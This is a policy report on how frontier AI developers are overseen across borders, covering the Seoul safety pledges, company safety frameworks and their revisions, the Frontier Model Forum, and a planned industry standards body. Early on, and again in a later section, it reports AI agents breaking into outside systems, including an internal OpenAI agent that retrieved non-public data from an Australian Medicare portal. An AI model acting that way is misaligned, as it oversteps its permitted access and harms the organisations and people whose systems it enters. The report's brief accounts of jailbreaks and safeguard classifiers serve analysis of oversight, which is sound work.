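# Oversight of frontier AI developers across borders through overlapping public and private arrangements

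## What it would take to oversee AI developers across borders

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies are subject to a mixture of voluntary pledges, industry bodies, testing agreements with government institutes, the European Union's AI Act and several American state laws, and no single authority oversees them. Which of these arrangements apply to a company depends on where it has offices, where it sells and what it has chosen to sign.

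Most of the leading developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, now owned by SpaceX. The rest are spread across several regions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the sixteen companies that signed safety pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 included Mistral AI from Europe, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia.

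### Why one country's rules may not protect people elsewhere

A company can train a model in one country and serve it to users in nearly every other. The model can also act over the internet on computers in places where nobody has chosen to use it. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to 19 June and OpenAI's first email to the agency responsible to 10 September, twelve weeks later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

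The agent was internal and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An Australian law restricting which models companies may sell there would probably not have covered it, because OpenAI was not selling it to anyone.

Lawyers describe this kind of problem in terms of home and host jurisdictions. A developer's home jurisdiction is where it is based, and a host jurisdiction is anywhere that people use its models or the models have effects. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, make a similar distinction between "developer countries" and "deployer countries". They expect only a few powerful states to be able to regulate the big developers effectively, while many others can still regulate how people use the models in their own markets. The Australian case fits this distinction poorly because nobody in Australia had deployed anything, which is a reason to prefer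 the broader term "host".

Home governments have more power over AI developers than host governments do. A home government can send officials to the company's offices and bind its directors, whereas a host government can mostly just threaten the company's access to its market. Home governments also make decisions that affect people abroad. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models. The directive appears in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Both home and host governments have less control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because neither the developer nor its government can recall copies already in circulation.

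### The five functions of oversight

Oversight has five functions: setting a standard, obtaining information, checking it independently, compelling correction, and doing these things across a border. Bank supervision offers an example of each, because banks also do business in many countries and their failures spread. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors, describes in its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) what a supervisor needs.

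Setting a standard means deciding what a company must do. Bank supervisors set minimum requirements, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and can raise them for banks that are riskier or more important to the financial system. The closest equivalent in AI is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Developers write these frameworks themselves, even where a law requires them to have one.

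The bank supervisor has full access to the bank's board, managers, staff and records, including records that outside service providers hold, and may visit its premises.

Checking a company's information independently is a separate task from collecting it, because a company can submit a complete file that is wrong. Bank supervisors examine banks on site and can commission outside experts, and the Basel principles require that neither government nor industry interfere with the supervisor's decisions. In AI, the developer usually tests its own model and writes up the results. CSIS cites researchers who insist that companies should not "grade their own homework", including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the working groups on the EU's code of practice.

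When a check finds problems, an overseer needs the power to compel correction. A bank supervisor can order changes, impose sanctions and finally revoke the bank's licence. Only licensed and supervised institutions may take deposits, so revocation shuts down the bank's main business. OpenAI argued in 2023 for licensing powerful AI models too, but neither the EU nor any US state went on to require such a licence.

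A bank's home supervisor also supervises its foreign activities. Before a foreign bank can open a branch, the host supervisor must confirm that the home supervisor does not object. The two can exchange confidential information, provided they use it only for supervision. The Basel criteria require evidence that such cooperation works in practice, and a signed agreement alone is not enough.

Transparency, advice and self-regulation are useful but fall short of oversight in this sense. A developer that publishes its safety framework tells outsiders what it intends to do, but nobody is required to verify this and nobody can order a change. Advice, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, leaves the decision with the company. A government laboratory's warning about a model is also advice if the laboratory has no power to delay the release. Self-regulation may include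 standards, audits and even penalties, but the company or an industry group writes the rules and decides what happens when they are broken.

### Overlapping rules with nobody on top

Political scientists call a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with no agreed hierarchy among them, a regime complex. Frontier AI is governed this way. A single model from an American company may come under California's law, the EU's AI Act, a testing agreement with a British institute and the Seoul pledges, none of which outranks the others. Their requirements often overlap. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including both laws and proposals, and found that all nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and mitigate risks. But the details differ. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's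 life is in imminent danger, while the EU's code sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the type of harm. A company covered by both has to meet both sets of deadlines.

Only some of these rules are legally binding. Breaking a binding rule has legal consequences, while breaking a voluntary commitment can at most damage the company's reputation. Binding and voluntary rules can work together, as they do in banking. An older edition of the Basel principles, reproduced in Better Regulation's *The Core Principles*, describes them as "a voluntary framework of minimum standards"; they become binding when a country writes them into its banking law. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act.

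An arrangement can be binding or voluntary whether a public or a private body runs it. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is public, but developers choose whether to let it test their models. Illinois law requires developers to use third-party evaluators, which can be private firms. A private auditor may also be working for the company it examines, which would concern a bank supervisor more than the auditor being private.

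### From the 2023 pledges to the present mixture

The mixture of public and private arrangements began in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight commitments. Among other things, the companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to publish reports on what the models can and cannot do. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

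The companies also pledged to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI soon announced one, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*.

Governments then met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety. Four large developers agreed there to open their systems for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Such voluntary arrangements, which let a government institute test a developer's model, are called access agreements. The main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and had become CAISSI by November 2026. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen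 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. The number of signatories has since grown to twenty.

Binding law came next, first in Europe, when the EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to "models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. About eighteen models exceeded that threshold in May 2026, according to the estimates CSIS uses from the research group Epoch AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The code of practice followed the Act in July 2025.

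In the United States, several states have moved to regulate AI developers, while the federal government has opposed state AI laws. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, S.B. 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, the same month President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws. Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026.

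Events in 2026 softened that position somewhat. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring government review before release, but its June order left review voluntary. Then OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other organisations' systems, and on 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they agreed to use independent auditors and to keep their tools from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation, which seems more accurate.

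The accord had no dates until December. The companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

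Britain has put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure a "Manchester Compact". The proposal covers human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). In early December several developers also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles are binding.

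### The arrangements in December 2026

An arrangement claims a function if its text or its sponsors promise it, whether or not anyone delivers.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Does it bind? | Functions it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | The companies themselves; the UK and South Korean governments announced them | No | Standard; information, through published frameworks; across a border, with signatories in several regions |
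| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Its member companies | No | Standard; information, among members |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies, with a White House task force | No; "morally binding" | Standard; independent check, by auditors the companies hire |
| Access agreements with UK AISI | UK government | No | Information; independent check; across a border, since it tests American models |
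| Access agreements with CAISI | US Commerce Department | No | Information; independent check |
| EU AI Act (2024) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes | All five |
| EU code of practice (2025) | AI Office and the signatory companies | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act | Standard; information; independent check, with exceptions; across a border |
| California S.B. 53 and New York RAISE Act (2025) | State authorities | Yes | Standard; information; correction, through penalties; possibly across a border, where a foreign developer does business in the state |
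| Illinois S.B. 315 (2026) | State authorities | Yes | As in California and New York, plus an independent check |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them | Unclear | Standard; across a border |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | UK government, through the G20 | Not yet agreed | Standard; information; independent check; across a border |

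## The Seoul commitments and how far companies have kept them

The Seoul pledges of May 2024 are more demanding than the White House commitments of a year earlier. Under them, each company has to decide in advance which risks it would not accept, publish those limits, and hold back any model that exceeds them.

### What the companies promised

The pledges are eight commitments under three outcomes. The table condenses the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

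| Outcome | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Companies identify, assess and manage risks | I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. III. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds. IV. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. V. Keep investing in their ability to do all this. |
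| Companies are accountable | VI. Adhere to the first five commitments, and assign roles and resources for doing so. |
| Companies are transparent to outsiders | VII. Publish how they are carrying out the commitments, and share sensitive details with trusted actors. VIII. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks and checking compliance. |

The strongest promise is in Commitment IV, under which a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below the company's thresholds. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, although governments at the summit planned to develop shared ones. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries (not including China) and the EU aimed to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

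The companies also agreed that their approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

The signatories come from several regions, but the commitments direct sensitive information mainly to each company's home government. A company should give "trusted actors" the details it cannot publish, and the only such actors the text names are its home government and any body that government appoints. Host governments have no claim to these details. An Australian agency worried about an American model would have to rely on what the company publishes or the US government passes on.

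### Who published a framework

The companies had until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework. By then, four more had joined the original sixteen: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government added the new names to the official page for the pledges, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

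Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The December edition lists the same twelve, so no other signatory had published one by then.

| Country | Published a framework | Had not published one by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
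| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

Counts of the missing frameworks differ slightly. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories without a published framework and treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight, which seems fairer because the companies had promised a framework for severe risks from frontier models.

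Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries did. The commitments are therefore less international in practice than the list of signatories suggests. xAI, one of the American companies, had only a draft at the deadline and finished its framework in August 2025. The commitments contain no penalty for publishing late or not at all.

### From a promise to a safeguard

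Under most frameworks, the developer tests its models for the dangerous capabilities it has named and adds safeguards when a model is close to having one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3. Separate AI models called classifiers screen what users ask and what the main model answers, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways around the classifiers. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's parameters.

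Anthropic also publishes dated goals for improving these safeguards. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it ran between April and September.

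That is much more specific than anything in the Seoul text. But Anthropic decides whether a model helps "significantly", and it set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. It aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports, which assess its models every three to six months. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

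### When a company rewrites its framework

Companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that both companies had weakened some commitments during 2025.

In its draft framework in February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. In the final framework in August, it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

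Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also now allows itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk to what competitors' models already pose.

Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company publishes and not what it does. But they found no clear justification for the changes, and the Seoul signatories had promised to give reasons. Both companies appear to have fallen short of that promise, whatever the merits of the new versions.

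Anthropic has explained itself more fully. It keeps a public log of its revisions, where in October 2024 it admitted several lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late. Some revisions still look convenient. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard.

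The February 2026 rewrite was a bigger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

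Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

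The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some conclude that safety pledges from AI companies are worthless. Anthropic kept the procedural promises it made in Seoul, since it published the change to its policy and argued for it at length. The substance of the change is harder to defend, because Commitment IV makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

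One threshold in the new policy is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years' worth of 2018–2024 progress into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

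At this threshold, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to measures such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems, but it does not commit the company to stop. Yet on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to pause, so this pause was voluntary and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. Pausing general release is also a smaller step than pausing development.

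### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, also produced the most detailed scoring of the frameworks. They scored all twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, and these four areas count equally. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% if it addresses the criterion moderately well and 100% if it does so in an exemplary way. A promise that the company "may" do something scores lower than a promise that it will.

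Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, for the version of its policy from before the February rewrite. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The companies received some of their lowest marks on things they promised in Seoul. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. No company scored above 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short, and all twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

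Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop these practices, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing commitment on each criterion. That is three times the median of 18%, so the strict benchmark explains only part of the gap. Copying may be harder than this suggests, however. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because it is easier to promise a safeguard that one's models do not yet need.

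These scores rate the written frameworks, and a company can write a good one and ignore it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. An outside reviewer could check for such lapses. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes several methods, from grading each commitment as written, which leaves a lot to interpretation if the commitment is vague, to first translating it into specific controls that a reviewer can inspect. G42 has committed to annual external audits. In 2025, Anthropic committed to a review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked.

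The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a more recent assessment that covers more than frameworks, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. But it judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides.

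### Later pledges: Hiroshima and Dumfries House

The G7 countries took a different approach, asking companies to answer a common set of questions. In October 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process, they agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It calls for measures such as internal and independent external testing, in proportion to the risks. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their systems and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers.

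The Hiroshima reports are easier to compare than safety frameworks, which each company organises in its own way, because all participants answer the same questions. But the OECD does not check the answers, and a company can complete the questionnaire without setting any threshold or promising to withhold a model. The Hiroshima framework therefore mainly serves one of the five functions, collecting information across borders.

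The Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation published on 4 December 2026, are less demanding still. Under the principles, as summarised in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and caution at the frontier is common sense. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only humans should decide whether to kill or convict a person, or to refuse them care or freedom. Other principles concern energy and water use, entry-level jobs and education.

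It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA signatories, while Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants who "contributed to the development" of the text. The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system and offers the principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called them an "important initiative" in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Unlike the Seoul pledges, the principles include no deadline or promised document that outsiders could check.

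### Do pledges change what companies do?

Sceptics think that pledges mostly record what companies already meant to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the Seoul summit. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored sixteen companies on their public conduct under those earlier commitments, is consistent with this view. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places with at least 66% each. Companies that signed in July 2023 also tended to score higher than those that signed later. All but one of the later signatories had more than fifteen months to comply, so the study suggests that the gap arose because the early signatories' ordinary business was closer to the commitments.

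That cannot be the whole explanation for Seoul, because nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after the summit, several in the days around the Paris deadline. The pledge probably did get companies to publish, but there is much less evidence that it has made any of them hold back a model. Anthropic's rewrite suggests that a company will drop a demanding promise if it thinks its competitors will not make the same sacrifice. Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should govern all frontier developers and that countries should harmonise their rules.

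The better argument for the pledges is that they gave legislators something to enforce. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Under S.B. 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become legally enforceable.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises works only if those promises are specific enough for a breach to be clear. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation in California, and a company that changes "will" to "may" gives a regulator less to enforce. If the law doesn't prescribe what the promises must contain, companies have a reason to promise less.

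## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned industry standards authority

A company that fears falling behind careless competitors could keep a demanding promise more easily if those competitors made the same one. Six large American developers already work on common standards through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that cannot enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on the regulator of American stockbrokers.

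### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its website, and the Forum still had only these six members two years later.

The Forum is a non-profit in the US tax category for business associations. Its members fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in financial year 2024 and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for companies as large as its members. All six board members in the report work for the member companies, four of them in policy or public affairs. The founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" in the Forum's *Our purpose*, but the annual report lists none.

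The Forum says it does not lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt to influence policymaking can be considered lobbying. By that broad definition the Forum probably does lobby, since it responds to federal consultations on AI policy and its executive director, Meserole (2026), has testified at a hearing.

### Guidance and research grants

The Forum mostly publishes guidance on writing and carrying out safety frameworks. Its technical reports explain how to assess dangerous capabilities, choose thresholds, add safeguards and use third-party assessors. A May 2025 brief describes an emerging consensus among companies on a biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Another brief proposes which results of biological tests companies should publish, share only with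 trusted experts or keep private.

Members are free to ignore all of this. Stelling and colleagues scored members' safety frameworks in 2025, and the scores varied widely, so membership did not guarantee a strong framework. The scores may understate the Forum's influence, though, because some of the frameworks were older than the technical reports.

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that its founding companies and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant went to SecureBio for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics, as well as companies, can use the test to check models.

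The Meridian Institute originally managed the fund. The Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The companies' own association now decides who gets the money, although one of the fund's aims is to make evaluation more independent.

### How members share information

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what the agreement covers.

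| What members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities: flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from |
| Threats: attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Possible attackers; their methods; technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; hacking; acting autonomously |

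If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that gets instructions for a biological weapon out of its own model and might work on others, it can send the prompts to the other five members in confidence. They can use the prompts to test their models, improve their safeguards or train the models to refuse, but not to make a product more capable. The agreement lists nine permitted uses, all concerning safety or security.

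These limits also help with competition law, because antitrust authorities may suspect competitors that exchange confidential technical information of coordinating in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, describes legal and technical arrangements meant to ensure antitrust compliance and protect intellectual property.

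The information that members share can include users' prompts, the model's answers, online identifiers and timestamps connected with suspected misuse, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*. Members must keep personal data confidential and use it only for AI safety and security. The Forum will give such data to government agencies in response to valid legal process, and may disclose it to help prevent death or serious injury.

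As of May 2026, governments had no regular access to the channel that Forum members use to exchange warnings. Only the Forum's six members had taken part in the pilot. The Forum was still exploring how it might share information with governments, and it planned to bring in other frontier developers first. The public gets the Forum's general guidance but not the warnings.

The Forum reports that by February 2026 its members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also drawn on the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer questions about biology or hacking that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and to build datasets for testing those answers. In May it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

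Neither account gives the number of warnings or an example of one that stopped an attack. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But an annual count of warnings and repairs would reveal little that attackers could use, and it would show outsiders whether members use the channel.

The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. It argues that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a duty to report. That concern is reasonable, especially for near misses, but the separation also allows a company to warn five competitors about a danger without warning any government. If OpenAI had used the channel after its agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, its American rivals could have learned of the problem before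 Australia did, and nothing in the Forum's description of the agreement would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

### What happens if a member becomes less safe

The Frontier Model Forum considers safety when it admits a company. Its *Membership* criteria require an applicant to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and disclose how it evaluates and reduces them. The applicant must also provide evidence that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment and that it supports outside evaluations. It must support the Forum financially for at least three years.

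The Forum's published criteria do much less to constrain a company after it joins. They contain no procedure for expelling a member whose safety record gets worse, for inspecting its models or records, or for penalising it. A company must show that its reviews could delay a model, but not that they ever have. When Google DeepMind weakened its safety framework in 2025, the criteria gave the Forum no obvious way to respond. Any decision to act against a member would be made by a board of people who work for that member and its competitors. An expelled company would lose access to the sharing channel and some of its reputation, but it could go on selling its models.

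The Forum's reach across borders is also limited, since all six members are American. Its membership rules seem to leave room for developers in Europe or Asia. They define a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company could be several months behind the leaders and still qualify.

### From a federal regulator to a private one

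The planned Standards Authority began as an idea for a body under government supervision. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. Google adopted the idea in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis published his own version, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as a US-led standards body on the FINRA model. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the industry would pay for the staff and computing power under his plan, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

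Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that the heads of the three companies, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all wanted independent tests before release and a single body that could certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models. Amodei wanted the government to have the most power. His regulator would be a federal agency that could block a release, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration.

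The idea also had supporters in government, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Republican senator Dave McCormick, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The White House drafted an executive order, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, also opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese financial news site's summary of American reporting.

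OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

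### What the Authority would do

The companies plan four main tasks for the Authority. It would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify outside auditors.

Turning promises into practices could be the most valuable of these. A common definition of words like "severe" would make breaches easier to identify, and no company could quietly rewrite a shared standard on its own.

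Certifying auditors is the Authority's most urgent task, because the companies in the White House accord are due to hire theirs by the end of December. Even if the Authority launches on schedule, it will probably be too late to certify those auditors, so each company will have to decide for itself who is qualified to audit it.

The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and would like the Authority to run additional tests. It is unclear how the two bodies would divide the work.

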